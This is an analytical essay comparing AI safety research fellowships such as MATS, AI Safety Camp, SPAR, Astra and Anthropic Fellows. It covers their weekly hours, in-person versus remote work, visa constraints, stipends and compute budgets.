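Part-time work has some advantages. A fellow who works ten hours a week and meets a mentor weekly gets advice after every ten hours of work rather than every 40, so a misunderstanding wastes less effort. Waiting several days for an experiment to run is also less of a problem for a fellow who has another job.

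An argument about one AI Safety Camp project shows why it matters to count hours correctly. While the camp was seeking funding, a critic compared a team's online write-up with a post the critic had written in nine person-weeks (a person-week is one person working full-time for a week). The critic considered that post not quite good enough to publish and thought the camp's was a bit weaker. The critic estimated that the camp project took 24 person-weeks, plus some of the project lead's time, assuming four people worked half-time for 12 weeks.

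A member of the team called the critic's estimate a significant overestimate and guessed 12 to 15 person-weeks. The team member had worked about ten hours a week. If all four did the same for 12 weeks, the total would be 480 hours, or 12 person-weeks. So the disagreement is almost entirely about whether participants worked 20 hours a week or 10 to 12.5. The team used about 2.7 times as much labor as the critic had needed by the critic's estimate, or 1.3 to 1.7 times as much by the team member's.

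The team member's estimate is more credible because it starts from hours that somebody worked, though it is still a guess about the other three people's hours. The team member also pointed out that the participants were beginners who spent a lot of the time learning the subject. Working part-time had been difficult, and the team member thought anyone judging the camp's research should take that difficulty into account. This is a fair defense of the team but a weaker defense of the format, because the project split about as much labor as one MATS fellow provides in 12 weeks between four people, at least one of whom found it difficult to work part-time.

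### Who can't come and what doesn't get finished

Full-time programs exclude people who can't leave a job, a degree or a family for three months, and longer programs exclude even more people. A student can fit a 12-week program from June to August into a summer vacation, but Astra runs from September to February, which would take up much of an academic year. An employee might get three months of unpaid leave, but would more likely have to resign to attend a five-month program.

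Term dates may matter less than expected, however. Students made up 30% of MATS fellows in summer 2023 and 48% the following winter, when most universities were teaching, so many students can evidently pause a degree or work around it. But these figures cover only people who took part, and those who didn't apply because of the 40-hour week don't appear in any retrospective.

Part-time programs lose potential applicants too. Ten hours a week is still a lot for somebody with a demanding job or small children. To help estimate the size of the field, Steiner made a rough guess that only 10 to 20% of those who wanted to try alignment research had the free time and motivation to apply to AI Safety Camp.

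The full-time programs have a better record of finishing research. Every LASR Labs group in 2024 submitted a paper, and most Anthropic fellows have produced a paper. The critic of AI Safety Camp found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's publication list, one in a second-tier journal and one at a workshop. The camp's organizers replied that they don't aim for prestigious publications, and pointed to about 50 research outputs from past camps, including forum posts.

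The gap in publications can't be attributed to hours alone, since Anthropic and LASR Labs also pay their fellows and select them more strictly. But hours probably matter too, because a part-time team has little time left after learning the subject and choosing a question. Part-time programs seem much easier to join and good enough for testing an interest in research. One participant in the 2021–22 camp said it influenced their decision to go deeper into AI safety, though MATS later had more effect on them. The case for full-time work is much stronger when the goal is to produce research.

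A part-time program can still be long. SPAR and AI Safety Camp ask for fewer hours a week than MATS and stop after about three months, unless a team arranges to continue. At 20 hours a week, a fellow would need 24 weeks to match the 480 hours of a 12-week MATS main phase. A six-month program at that pace would be open to many people who can't leave their jobs, and it would leave more time to recover if a project starts badly. However, some fellows would surely drop out along the way, and weekly mentor meetings would double from 12 to 24. Meeting every two weeks would keep the mentor's time the same, with one meeting for every 40 hours of work, as at MATS.

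## In person or remote, and the limits set by visas

MATS runs its main phase in person and considers remote fellows case by case, based mostly on the mentor's preference. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are entirely online. Part of the difference is cost, since an online program doesn't have to house anyone or rent an office. But organizers also disagree about how much fellows lose by working remotely, and some fellows work remotely because they can't get a visa.

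### What fellows gain by being there

MATS urges fellows to come in person because it considers daily contact with the cohort, and with other people in AI safety, a core part of the program. Many fellows in winter 2023–24 seem to have agreed. Rocket and colleagues found that nearly a third of them considered their peers the most valuable part of the program, while 38% chose mentorship. One fellow whose mentor was not very involved got enough guidance from another fellow, a research manager and conversations around the office.

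Berkeley also makes it easier to meet researchers from outside the program. That winter, MATS took fellows to lunch at FAR Labs, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, and to dinner at Constellation, and held a career fair with 12 organizations. The lunch disappointed some fellows because there were too few researchers for the number of fellows, which left little time to talk with them.

MATS tried to measure these connections by asking fellows, at the start and end of the program, how many professionals they could approach for half an hour of career advice and how many people they knew who might plausibly join them on a project. Remote fellows reported smaller increases than the others, which Rocket and colleagues took as a sign that the networking events had helped. But only five of the 63 fellows were fully remote, so one person with an unusually large or small network could change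 that group's result a lot. Remote fellows may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having family commitments that left them less time to meet people.

Staff in the same building can also notice when something is wrong. One fellow recalled that the community manager saw they were overworked and told them to take a break. Another felt burnt out, and the community manager happened to be around to talk. A remote fellow would probably have had to book a call, which people in that state often put off.

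A fellow can move to Berkeley and still see their mentor only on a screen. On-site staff are especially useful then, because the research manager can help the fellow in person and keep the mentor informed. Fellows gave remote mentoring mixed reviews. One had a single call of 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end of the program and got almost no help between calls, while another praised the insight of a mentor who was present only "virtually".

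Working in person has drawbacks besides the expense. In winter 2023–24, fellows lived and worked on the same campus in Berkeley, and MATS worried that they would never stop working. Of the 56 who answered a survey, 44 thought the balance was right and eight thought they had worked too much. Some mentors had more trouble with the campus. One had to meet fellows on a couch in a public area, and another kept getting interrupted. AI Safety Camp's coordinator mentioned a more serious risk, that somebody crosses another person's boundaries at a closing party where organizers serve alcohol and fail to keep an eye on people.

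### What AI Safety Camp participants thought of working online

Charlie Steiner interviewed people from the camp in early 2022 and expected them to care whether they met in person. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* reports that they didn't, and that most thought they would prefer the remote version, though they hadn't tried both. Since remote work is also cheaper and easier to organize, Steiner considered this a strong argument for running group projects online. Steiner acknowledged that the result might be specific to machine learning projects, but thought every kind of team should at least try collaborating over chat and shared documents.

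The interviews are good evidence that online projects can be pleasant and worthwhile, but much weaker evidence that participants lost nothing by working remotely. People who dislike working online are less likely to join an online camp. Those who do join can report being tired of video calls, but they can't know whether they would have met a future employer in person.

The camp's coordinator only partly agreed with Steiner, thinking that the online edition might suit teams of machine learning engineers but that conceptual research may go better at a physical retreat, with spontaneous conversations and a flip chart. The coordinator also said that connections made through the camp had mattered a lot for some alumni's careers. Some connections can evidently form online, since one participant in the 2022 online edition, a 61-year-old novelist, made friendships they expected to last.

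Participants' goals may explain why they didn't miss meeting in person. Steiner guessed that about 35% of the camp's value came from people testing whether research suited them, and only 15% from the research itself. People can learn at home whether they like research. For future in-person editions, the coordinator guessed that the two figures would swap. If so, a program that mainly aims to produce research has more reason to pay for an office than one that lets people try research for the first time.

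### Programs that mix the two

The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp of summer 2025 taught 12 people online for five weeks and then brought them together in Finland for a week of projects. It was mostly a taught course, so it is only a rough guide to fellowships. Its organizers chose online study because they had little money and about a month to prepare. They thought a fixed curriculum would work better online than open-ended research, so they kept the in-person week for projects.

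The remote weeks worked for individual study but not for collaboration. The organizers set up a virtual office and offered to match people for pair programming, but pair programming happened only a few times. Participants moved through the material at different speeds, and they hadn't got to know each other because the organizers had planned no regular social activities at the start. They also lived up to 16 time zones apart, so the nine-to-five workdays of those farthest apart didn't overlap.

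The organizers also learned that they had to actively check whether participants were having problems. Some participants were rarely online at the same time as the teacher, who discovered in individual calls that several were very stressed. A short conversation usually helped, and sometimes the teacher and participant agreed to cut part of the workload. Staff can notice problems remotely, but they need to schedule the contact that would happen by chance in an office.

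The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship spreads its in-person time more evenly. In early 2026, fellows met for an opening weekend and then for up to two days a week over seven weeks, and then had three more weeks of support to finish their projects. Only the Saturdays were compulsory. The weekly plan set aside two hours for lunch, the same as for the main discussion, and five to ten hours for project work, some of it at home. This schedule suits people who live nearby and are working or studying, but the program is a poor fit for others because it offered no stipend, accommodation or help with visas, and set a significantly higher bar for international applicants.

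Unlike Steiner's interviewees, Sydney's organizers have experience of both formats. They ran their first round in person and their second online, and judged the online round "subjectively much less effective". However, the first round had only five fellows, and the organizers don't say how they compared the two. Several people from the online round now work in AI safety too.

A program that can bring people together only briefly has to decide when to do it. CHIRP's opening weekend lets people form teams before they work apart, while the Finnish bootcamp held its in-person week at the end, when participants knew enough to do a project. The bootcamp's experience supports meeting early, because participants who hadn't got to know each other rarely worked together. Even in the project week, only three pairs formed and everyone else worked alone. A weekend at each end might lead to more collaboration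 than a single week at the end, but people who live far away would have to pay for two flights.

### Berkeley, London or another city

For summer 2025, MATS told applicants to expect to work from Berkeley and offered its London office as an exception for fellows with certain UK-based mentors and those who couldn't get a US visa in time. It now lists both cities as locations for the main phase, though most fellows have historically worked from Berkeley.

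The San Francisco Bay Area has the most concentrated community of AI safety researchers, followed by London. Fellows who do their extension in London have often worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that hosts talks by outside researchers. In 2024, MATS arranged for its extension fellows to visit Google DeepMind, where they could pitch their projects to safety researchers.

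For an individual fellow, the mentor's location may matter more than the size of the local community. Five in the afternoon in London is usually nine in the morning in Berkeley, so a fellow in one city and a mentor in the other share almost no normal working hours. They can still have a weekly call, but a quick question may have to wait until the next day. This is presumably why MATS assigns offices largely by mentor preference. Other cities make sense when the work depends on being there. MATS counts Washington, D.C., among its hubs for extensions, which is convenient for fellows who study US policy.

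In the extension that ran from April to July 2024, fellows were free to choose where they worked, and many chose none of these cities. While it was under way, Rocket and colleagues reported that 56% of the 36 fellows were in London, 11% in Berkeley and the rest elsewhere. The final split was about 45% in London, 11% in Berkeley and 45% remote, so around four fellows who had planned to be in London seem to have worked remotely instead. Of those who had signed up for the London office, 17% used it little or not at all.

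Fellows who worked remotely mainly cited visas and personal reasons. Some already lived in the United States and preferred to work from another part of the country rather than move to Berkeley. Nobody dropped out, and everyone worked full-time. They already had projects, mentors and collaborators from ten weeks together, which makes remote work much easier than it would be for a beginner. They still had trouble meeting people, and fellows asked MATS to do more to connect those working remotely.

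Immigration rules also gave MATS a reason to hold extensions in London. Fellows from abroad could typically visit the US for up to three months, which covered the ten-week main phase but not a four-month extension. In the UK, they could get permission to do independent research for up to six months.

### How US visa rules shape a program

About half of MATS fellows are international, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. MATS provides J-1 exchange visitor visas to fellows who need one to come to Berkeley. A small program can't easily do the same, because only organizations approved by the US State Department can sponsor J-1 visitors. A program without that approval has to find an approved sponsor and act as the host.

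The J-1 visa covers several categories of visitor, and MATS doesn't say which it uses. The category matters for anyone who hopes to stay for an extension, because it limits how long they can stay. The table below combines definitions from eCFR's *Categories of participant eligibility*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, with maximum stays from the US Forest Service's *Program Categories & Time Limitations*. The last two columns apply those limits to a 12-week main phase followed by an extension in Berkeley.

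| J-1 category | Who qualifies | Longest stay | Room for a 6-month extension (about 9 months in all) | Room for a 12-month extension (about 15 months in all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term scholar | Professors, researchers and people with similar education or accomplishments | 6 months | No | No |
| Intern | Students at foreign institutions, or people who graduated from one in the past 12 months | 12 months | Yes | No |
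| Trainee | People with a foreign degree and a year of related work abroad, or five years of such work | 18 months | Yes | Yes |
| Research scholar | People who come mainly to do research | 5 years | Yes | Yes |

The intern and trainee categories fit career changers poorly. Interns have to work in their academic field and trainees in their occupational field, so a lawyer who wants to move into AI policy would find it easier to qualify than a chemist who wants to study language models. Someone who graduated 18 months ago and has worked for six months doesn't qualify for either category.

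These categories also impose conditions on the program itself. eCFR's *Trainees and interns* requires at least 32 hours a week, continuous on-site supervision by experienced staff, and a signed training plan before the sponsor issues the visa paperwork. The hours requirement may be why MATS doesn't let J-1 holders use its 20-hour option in the US. A fellow with a remote mentor would also need a suitable supervisor on site, which gives a program another reason to employ research staff.

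Trainees who finish one program must spend at least two years outside the US before they can start another. A fellow could not go straight from MATS to Astra, for instance, if both programs used the trainee category. Such rules favor a single long stay over a series of short fellowships.

Visas also force programs to choose people early. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory that hosts many foreign researchers, allows a month for its own J-1 paperwork and then a week to several months for the visa. MATS leaves nine to eleven weeks between its November offers and the January start, so a fellow whose visa is slow could miss the start even if the rest of the paperwork goes smoothly. OpenAI promised to notify applicants by 25 July for a 14 September start, only about seven weeks later, but its fellows can begin remotely.

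US policy has also been changing quickly. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that would give J-1 visitors a fixed date by which to leave (Stony Brook University, *DHS Final Rule*, 2026). Before the rule, they could generally stay for as long as they met the terms of their program. A MATS extension starts only about two weeks after the main phase ends, so under the rule, fellows who had to apply to the government for more time might not get an answer before they were due to start. In September, a judge blocked the rule nationwide while the case continues (Anderson, *Judge Blocks Immigration Rule Limiting Students to Four Years*, 2026).

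That ruling doesn't remove the uncertainty. The State Department separately proposed stricter standards for sponsors and changes to the timing of J-1 extensions, according to *Final Rule on F, J, and I Nonimmigrant Visas Duration of Status*. The US travel ban on nationals of certain countries was still in effect on 1 September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. If the ban keeps out an accepted applicant, a program can do little except offer a place in another country or online.

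### Who can use London instead

MATS says it can probably offer a place in London to fellows who have difficulty getting a US visa. But it doesn't provide visa support for London, so the offer helps people who already have the right to work in the UK, or whose plans fit the rules for visitors.

As of May 2025, the UK government's *Immigration Rules Appendix Visitor* let researchers visit to collaborate or conduct research, either for a project related to their job abroad or independently. Many fellowship projects seem to fit that description. According to the University of Oxford, academic visitors could do only their own private research before January 2024, but they can now collaborate with others on a short visit.

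The University of Oxford's *Visitor visa changes* limits the academic visitor category to people employed by an academic institution outside the UK, and directs students and others to different visas. On that reading, the category would exclude most career-changing engineers and the many fellows who are still students. Oxford also says that visitors can do collaborative research only if they come for six months or less. A fellow who spent both the main phase and a six-month extension in London would need about nine months.

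Stipends are a further problem because, according to the law firm Gherson's *Standard Visitor visa*, visitors generally can't accept payment from a UK source for what they do in the country, with exceptions such as reasonable travel expenses. A grant from a US nonprofit such as MATS may be acceptable, but a monthly payment from a British program looks much riskier. British programs that want fellows from abroad may therefore need to arrange work visas, which takes time and money, or admit only people who already have permission to work.

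An applicant who can't get into either country needs a remote place, which at MATS depends mostly on the mentor. Before the application deadline, programs could ask mentors whether they would supervise someone remotely and publish the answers, so that applicants who expect visa trouble know which streams to choose.

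## Stipends and living costs

A fellow who moves to Berkeley or London for three months usually gives up other income and may still be paying rent at home. Rocket and colleagues see the stipend as a way to remove financial barriers that keep promising researchers out of AI safety. The size of these barriers depends on what the fellow would otherwise be doing. At the start of the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, 21% of fellows expected that without the program they would be working at a technology company outside AI safety, and 13% expected they would be taking classes.

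The stipend also affects how people see the program. One MATS alumnus would have come without pay, but took the money as a credible sign that "this is a serious programme that expects to get serious people". Because many people apply to several programs at once, organizers compete with one another as well as with employers. Paying less lets the same budget cover more fellows, which is why MATS cut its stipend in 2023.

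### The 2023 cut

MATS, then called SERI MATS, advertised a stipend of $16,000 for two months of full-time research, or about $50 an hour. By summer 2023 the rate was $40 an hour. For the following winter, MATS and AI Safety Support, which offered the stipends as grants, lowered it to $30 an hour, or $4,800 for a four-week month.

The stipend cut was based on surveys of alumni. On average, alumni would have taken part for $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour. That average includes the 35% who would have taken part for nothing; among the rest, it was $3,486 a month.

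The share of people a stipend would satisfy is a better guide to what a program should pay than the average minimum, because a stipend set at the average of $2,160 would lose everyone whose minimum was higher. By their own account, $4,800 was enough for 85% of alumni, so about one in seven would have turned down the new rate. Rocket and colleagues considered this rate sufficient and noted that it was still more than comparable academic mentorship programs paid. Constellation then chose the same rate for its own winter programs.

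MATS asked some of the alumni who had given low figures to explain them. They mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could return to, and an expectation of earning little while they changed careers. They also mentioned the free housing, office and food. A program that doesn't provide housing therefore can't assume that $2,160 would satisfy its average fellow.

These answers also weaken one argument for low pay. MATS kept its stipend below what fellows could earn in an industry internship, partly to deter people who weren't motivated by safety. But most of the reasons alumni gave were about their finances. A low stipend puts off committed applicants who have no savings, even if it also puts off people who only want the money.

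A later MATS analysis of alumni careers gives the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, which would mean there was no cut. This is probably a mistake, since $4,800 was the winter rate and Rocket and colleagues list the reduction from $40 to $30 among their four main changes. The later analysis also puts the share of alumni willing to come unpaid at 30% rather than 35%. Some difference is expected, because the 30% comes from a 2024 survey, which 46% of alumni from the first four rounds completed.

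### Whether the cut paid for 18 more fellows

Rocket and colleagues report that lowering the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let MATS accept about 18 more fellows. Over ten weeks of 40 hours, each fellow received $12,000 instead of $16,000. Stipends for all 63 fellows came to $756,000, which would have paid for 47 fellows at the old rate, so by this calculation the lower rate paid for 16 extra places rather than about 18.

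The other two may come from Neel Nanda's remote training before the main phase, where 24 trainees received $4,800 each. If their pay would also have been a third higher at the old rate, the training would have cost another $38,400, slightly more than two full stipends. That brings the total to almost exactly 18. Rocket and colleagues don't show their calculation, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that they counted only stipends.

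Each extra fellow also needs housing, meals and a flight. If these cost another $12,000 per fellow, the budget that covered 63 fellows at the new rate would have covered 54 at the old one, so the cut would have paid for nine places instead of 16. The figure of 16 could still be right if MATS was short of stipend money in particular. Another organization offered the stipends, and MATS had just taken over a campus for housing and offices, so it may have had spare rooms.

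MATS had a use for the money it saved, because it couldn't afford as many fellows that winter as its mentors wanted. It considered the applicants it narrowly rejected "generally quite talented". Rocket and colleagues add that the budget isn't really fixed, because donors may give more when each place costs less.

The same cut would achieve less today. For summer 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for compute. If fellows spent all the compute money, cutting the stipend by a quarter would save only 11% of the combined cost. In a cohort of 63, that would fund seven more places, before counting housing.

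### Who was missing from the survey

The survey missed anyone who had stayed away because of the pay. The alumni who responded also knew how much they had gained from the program, which an applicant can't know. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge both problems but say they would exist at any stipend level. They had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the pay, and they expect that even the best possible stipend would deter somebody.

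This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the cut was harmless, because the number of people a program loses depends on what it pays. A better defense is that MATS wanted to know whom it would lose by going from $40 to $30, and its survey could reach the people who would accept $40 but not $30. They are presumably most of the 15% who wanted more than $4,800. That figure is probably too low because of hindsight, but it is still informative. The survey can't measure how many more people would have come for $50 or $60.

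Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on who those 15% are. Suppose 100 people are good enough to admit, ten of them would become exceptional researchers, and nobody can tell in advance which ten. At $40 an hour, MATS can afford 47 of the 100, and on average 4.7 of them will be exceptional. At $30 an hour, 15 people drop out, but MATS can afford 63 of the remaining 85. If the dropouts are as likely to be exceptional as the others, MATS gets 6.3 exceptional researchers on average. If five of the ten exceptional people drop out, it gets only 3.7, despite having 16 more fellows than at $40.

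MATS has particular reason to worry about the second case, because it expects a few fellows to account for most of its impact. In the same retrospective, it said it wanted to reach more experienced researchers and engineers, who tend to have the highest salaries to give up. Rocket and colleagues don't report whether the alumni with the highest minimums were also the strongest fellows. MATS could have checked this by comparing the survey answers with mentors' ratings.

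### Back to $40 an hour

MATS kept its pay close to the reduced rate for about three years, then restored the earlier rate. The table converts each advertised stipend to weekly and hourly rates, assuming a 40-hour week and, where MATS quotes a monthly sum, a four-week month.

| Round | Advertised stipend | Per week | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before summer 2023 | $16,000 for two months | About $2,000 | About $50 |
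| Summer 2023 | $40 an hour | $1,600 | $40 |
| Winter 2023–24 | $30 an hour | $1,200 | $30 |
| Round with a September 2025 deadline | $14,400 for 12 weeks | $1,200 | $30 |
| Summer 2026 | $15,000 for 12 weeks | $1,250 | $31.25 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | $1,250 | $31.25 |
| Winter and summer 2027 | $19,200 for 12 weeks | $1,600 | $40 |

The figure for the September 2025 deadline comes from a listing on Longterm Wiki, and the others come from MATS. Because of inflation, $40 an hour buys less now than it did in 2023.

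MATS's stipend for winter 2027 is $1,600 a week, as listed on its own page. Its call for applications offers $6,400 a month, which works out to the same amount. Larkin's directory lists $1,250 a week, most likely because it still shows the rate MATS paid in summer 2026.

The increase to $1,600 is 28%, so MATS could have paid 128 stipends at the old rate for every 100 at the new one. The 2023 reasoning seems to favor funding more people at the old rate, especially as MATS accepted only about 5% of applicants for summer 2026. MATS doesn't explain the increase in its call. It may have more money, or it may want to attract particular people who have good offers elsewhere.

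Competition is a plausible explanation, because LASR Labs raised its own stipend by 36% between summer 2026 and winter 2027.

### What the programs pay in a week

The table below compares six programs, including the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs a nine-week summer fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A dash means the program doesn't list the benefit.

| Program and round | Advertised stipend | Per week | Housing | Food | Travel |
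|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | $19,200 for 12 weeks | $1,600 | Provided | Lunch and dinner on weekdays | To and from the program |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | £15,000 for 13 weeks | £1,154 | — | Provided | Flights |
| Astra, September 2026 | $8,400 a month for 5 months | About $1,940 | — | Shared daily meals | — |
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | $3,850 or £2,310 a week | $3,850 or £2,310 | — | — | — |
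| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027, economics and policy | $4,615 or £3,440 a week | $4,615 or £3,440 | — | — | — |
| CBAI, summer 2026 | $10,000 for 9 weeks | $1,111 | Free for fellows from elsewhere | Weekday meals | — |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | None | $0 | Remote | Remote | Remote |

Most of these figures come from the programs' own pages. The exceptions are CBAI's terms, which come from the AI-written listing *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*, and Anthropic's January rates, which come from a job site's copy of an Anthropic advertisement. The advertisement covers only the economics and policy workstream, so fellows in technical research may receive a different amount.

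Monthly stipends are not always directly comparable between programs. Astra pays $8,400 a month, 31% more than the $6,400 at MATS. But if Constellation pays Astra fellows by the calendar month, they get only 21% more per week, because MATS counts four weeks to a month and a calendar month has about 4.3.

Anthropic pays far more than the other programs. In summer 2026, its US fellows received more than three times the weekly rate at MATS. Its January rates for economics and policy are 20% higher in dollars and 49% higher in pounds, which would bring British fellows' pay much closer to that of American fellows. But Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so only people who can already work in the US, the UK or Canada can receive these stipends. LASR Labs pays far less but helps fellows from abroad get a UK visa.

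SPAR can operate without stipends because its fellows can keep their jobs or stay enrolled. If it paid the $30 an hour that MATS chose in 2023, each fellow would cost between $1,950 and $7,800 for a three-month project, depending on their weekly hours. At $7,800 each, SPAR could pay two or three fellows with the money for one MATS stipend in winter 2027. Stipends would let some people take part who need every spare hour for paid work, but SPAR would have to raise much more money or admit fewer people, and the purpose of the program is to admit many.

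Some people will also do more demanding work unpaid. In winter 2023–24, MATS didn't have enough money to pay everyone in Nanda's training, and 15 people took part without a stipend. But the training lasted only five weeks and could be done from home, so they gave up much less than they would have in an unpaid full-time program in Berkeley.

### Cash or a free room

The weekly rates above understate what MATS and CBAI provide, because both also house fellows. Astra pays about $340 a week more than MATS, or $1,470 a month, so an Astra fellow has more money left than a MATS fellow only if they find a room in Berkeley for less than that. The LASR Labs stipend comes to about $1,550 a week, at about $1.34 to the pound (the ratio between Anthropic's January rates). That is close to what MATS pays, but LASR fellows also have to pay rent in London.

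Anthropic paid its US fellows $2,250 a week more than MATS does. That is over $9,000 a month, far more than a room costs, so MATS's free housing doesn't make up the difference. Fellows who work remotely may not have to move at all.

Free housing helps fellows who come from far away and have little money saved. Renting a room for 12 weeks is hard to arrange from another country, and a landlord may want a deposit before the first stipend payment arrives. Free housing also helps MATS, because fellows can start work on the first day. One alumnus called it "amazing" to concentrate on work for two months without having to think about food or logistics. MATS also values shared housing and meals because they help fellows meet future collaborators.

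Cash is better than free housing for fellows who already live nearby, can stay with friends or need space for a family. MATS offers a private room, which isn't much use to someone with a partner and two children. A free room in Berkeley also doesn't help a fellow pay a mortgage or lease elsewhere. Cash lets people save by living cheaply, but MATS warns that fellows may owe tax on their stipends depending on where they are resident.

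Some programs give extra help only to people who have to move. CBAI gives them free housing, while the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives them cash. LawAI's winter 2027 fellowship in Cambridge, England, pays £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for fellows who relocate. Over about ten weeks, the relocation payment adds about £700 a week. Pivotal's £2,000 towards housing adds about £220 a week over its nine-week program. Both CBAI and LawAI avoid spending their housing budgets on people who already live nearby, but local fellows still have rent to pay. At CBAI, they pay it out of the same $1,111 a week that fellows with free housing receive.

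According to Larkin, MATS provides housing in Berkeley but gives fellows in London a housing stipend, though MATS itself lists housing as a benefit in both cities. A program could also let each fellow choose between a room and its value in cash. However, organizers usually have to book rooms before they know who is coming, and an empty room costs as much as an occupied one. They could reduce the risk of paying for empty rooms by asking applicants which option they prefer before booking.

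## Compute budgets and access to models

A stipend covers a fellow's living costs, but experiments cost money too. Fellows who want to train a model or study its inner workings usually rent processors by the hour to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Fellows who only need to see how a model behaves can send requests to a commercial model through its API, the interface that other software uses, and pay for the text they send and receive. They can also pay this way for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code.

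These costs are hard to pay out of pocket. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow from the January–March 2026 round says they once assumed an ordinary salary would cover the experiments, but now thinks serious work needs funding. MATS budgeted $1,000 a week for each fellow, and this fellow and a teammate asked for $3,000 more. A few fellows spent over $40,000 in three months on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how each one scores.

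### What the programs offer

| Program and round | Compute budget | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $12,000 for 12 weeks | — |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $8,000 a month | — |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month | Higher limit for technical tracks |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2025 pilot | About $10,000 per fellow per month | Shared by all fellows; also for other research costs |
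| Anthropic Fellows, May 2026 to January 2027 | About $15,000 a month | — |
| Astra, September 2026 | Up to $15,000 a month | Empirical stream only |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, September 2026 | API credits, amount not stated | Other resources "as appropriate" |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Up to $30,000 per project | Projects apply for a grant |

MATS announced a compute budget of $12,000 for summer 2026, or $1,000 a week, but this figure may be out of date. According to *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, MATS planned to double the weekly amount for that round.

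SPAR's limit is more generous than it looks, because its fellows work part-time. If four fellows each work ten hours a week for 13 weeks, a full $30,000 grant gives them about $58 of compute per hour of work. A MATS fellow with $12,000 in summer 2026 had $25 per hour, and an Astra fellow can have about $85. But many SPAR projects probably receive much less than the full grant, or nothing.

Programs also differ in how much compute they fund for policy researchers. For fellows in Astra's strategy and governance stream, Constellation lists $2,000 for travel and no compute budget, while MATS offers up to $8,000 a month for compute on its non-technical tracks. MATS doesn't explain why the figure is so high for fellows who have little use for rented processors, but they could spend it on AI models that search documents or help with forecasts.

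### What $15,000 a month buys

The table below converts the monthly budget at Anthropic and Astra into processor time and model use. The processor prices come from Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* and the model prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

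| Purchase | Unit price | Amount for $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 SXM processor | $2.19 an hour | 6,849 hours |
| Nvidia H100 SXM processor | $4.39 an hour | 3,417 hours |
| Nvidia B200 processor | $7.99 an hour | 1,877 hours |
| Short model call (2,000 tokens in, 500 out) | 3.6 cents | About 417,000 calls |
| Long run by an AI agent | About $10 | About 1,500 runs |

The budget is ample for studying the inner workings of small models. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Running one H100 for 160 working hours a month would cost a fellow about $700. A model with 70 billion parameters needs at least two H100s to hold it, and training it takes several times as much memory.

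The current compute budgets at Anthropic, Astra and the technical tracks of MATS are just enough for reinforcement learning. The fellows who spent $40,000 in three months averaged over $13,000 a month, which is within those limits. However, running eight H100s for a whole month would cost about $25,600, so a fellow can't keep even one large machine in continuous use. Training anything close to a leading commercial model from scratch would cost far more than these budgets allow.

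Simple tests of a model's behavior are cheap. Suppose a fellow writes 1,000 questions in four versions and asks each version ten times. At 3.6 cents a call, the 40,000 calls cost $1,440. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the total rises to $9,440. Fellows who can wait for results may pay less, since Anthropic has charged half price for batched requests to some of its models.

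Testing agents costs more because an agent may reread everything it has done so far before each new step. In the table's example, an agent reads 500,000 new tokens, rereads 4.5 million old ones and writes 100,000. The run costs about $10, including a charge for storage, because Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for rereading stored text. If a fellow overlooks the storage setting, the same run would cost $44, and the monthly budget would cover about 340 runs instead of 1,500.

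Prices can also change between the day a program announces a budget and the day a fellow spends it. $15,000 now buys 25% fewer hours on an H100 SXM than it did in June 2026, when an hour cost $3.29 (*RunPod GPU rental pricing*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, however, costs 20% less per token than the model it replaced, so the same money buys 25% more tokens. A program that promised GPU hours instead of a dollar amount would protect fellows from changes in rental prices, but it would take on that risk itself.

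Renting more processors at once doesn't necessarily cost more. The fellow in the early 2026 round switched from running two processors overnight for eight hours to running 32 for half an hour. Both use 16 processor-hours, which cost about $70 on H100s, but the shorter run leaves time for several more experiments the same day. The fellow later moved to a service that cost about 1.5 times as much and took almost no time to set up. On a $70 experiment that adds $35, less than MATS now pays a fellow for an hour's work.

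### Allowances, pools and requests

Organizers can give each fellow a fixed compute allowance, let the cohort share one pool, or approve requests one at a time. Fixed allowances are the quickest for fellows, who can start an experiment without asking anyone. But projects differ so much in cost that any single amount will be too high for some fellows and too low for others.

Suppose a program has 12 fellows and $120,000 a month for compute. Nine fellows need $5,000 each and three need $25,000 each. If everyone gets $10,000, the nine have a combined $45,000 more than they need, and the other three are $45,000 short in total. If they share the money, it covers every project exactly.

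In Anthropic's 2025 pilot, fellows shared a compute pool of about $10,000 per person per month. A pool works best when somebody tracks what each fellow is likely to need. Otherwise, fellows who start early can use up the money before slower projects reach their expensive stage, and each fellow gains little by limiting their own spending. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* describes a smaller version in which the program covers compute for each team. Teammates can at least see what the others are spending.

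Approval on request suits SPAR because many of its projects may need little or no compute. Organizers can also question a doubtful experiment before paying for it. But waiting for approval can delay a project, and SPAR doesn't say how long its decisions take. Outside the fellowships, OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, but it reviews applications only every three months and can take another four weeks to deliver the credits. Someone who just missed a review could wait four months, which is longer than the main phase of MATS.

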